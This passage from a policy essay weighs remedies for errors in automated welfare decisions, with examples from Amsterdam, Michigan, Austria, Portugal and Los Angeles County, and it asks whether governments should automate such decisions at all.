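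Publishing tribunal rulings has limits. An agency can concede a case before there is a ruling to publish, as British benefits officials often do. Tribunals could publish the number of concessions and the reasons for them without naming anyone. Agencies may also disagree with a ruling and carry on as before, though this is harder when the ruling is public.

### Whether to automate at all

All these remedies accept that the system exists. Amsterdam's council of recipients thought the city should not build Smart Check at all, and some critics say the same of all automated decisions about poor people. Michigan's experience is one argument for this view. According to Dedyaev, the state turned on automatic fraud findings with one administrative decision, and undoing the damage took nine years of lawsuits and legislation. It may be wiser not to build a system if its mistakes are hard to learn about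 and slow to reverse.

But human decisions can be just as hard to challenge. Missouri's food assistance applicants could not get through to a person, and British tribunals often overturn disability decisions made by human officials. Software at least treats similar cases alike, which makes its errors easier to find in a sample. In South Africa, the claimants wanted people to be able to apply in person but did not ask the government to abolish online applications. With about 15 million people in the system, manual checks of each one would be either far too slow or cursory.

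The objection is stronger when a system exists only to create suspicion. Philip Alston, then the UN's expert on extreme poverty, argued that governments should look for technology that improves welfare instead of catching cheats. Some countries use data to pay people who haven't applied. Since 2015 Austria has paid family allowance for most newborns without an application, because the registry office already knows about the birth. In 2016 Portugal began giving poor households an electricity discount automatically, and the number receiving it rose from under 200,000 to more than 600,000. Many of those households had presumably qualified before without claiming, and they got the discount without having to complain or even know about it.

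Automatic payment still depends on good records, and people who work informally or have moved often may be missing from them. Officials who overpay someone may also demand the money back later, as they did under Robodebt. Automatic payment is therefore much safer for claimants if the state bears the cost of its own mistakes.

Los Angeles County uses a model to find people at risk of becoming homeless so that staff can offer them help. If the model ranks someone too high, that person may get help they didn't need. Dedyaev codes appeals as not applicable to this system because it makes no decision against anyone. That seems too generous, since a person the model ranks too low loses a chance of help and never finds out. The county has at least agreed to an independent experiment, which should show what happens both to people who get the help and to people who don't.
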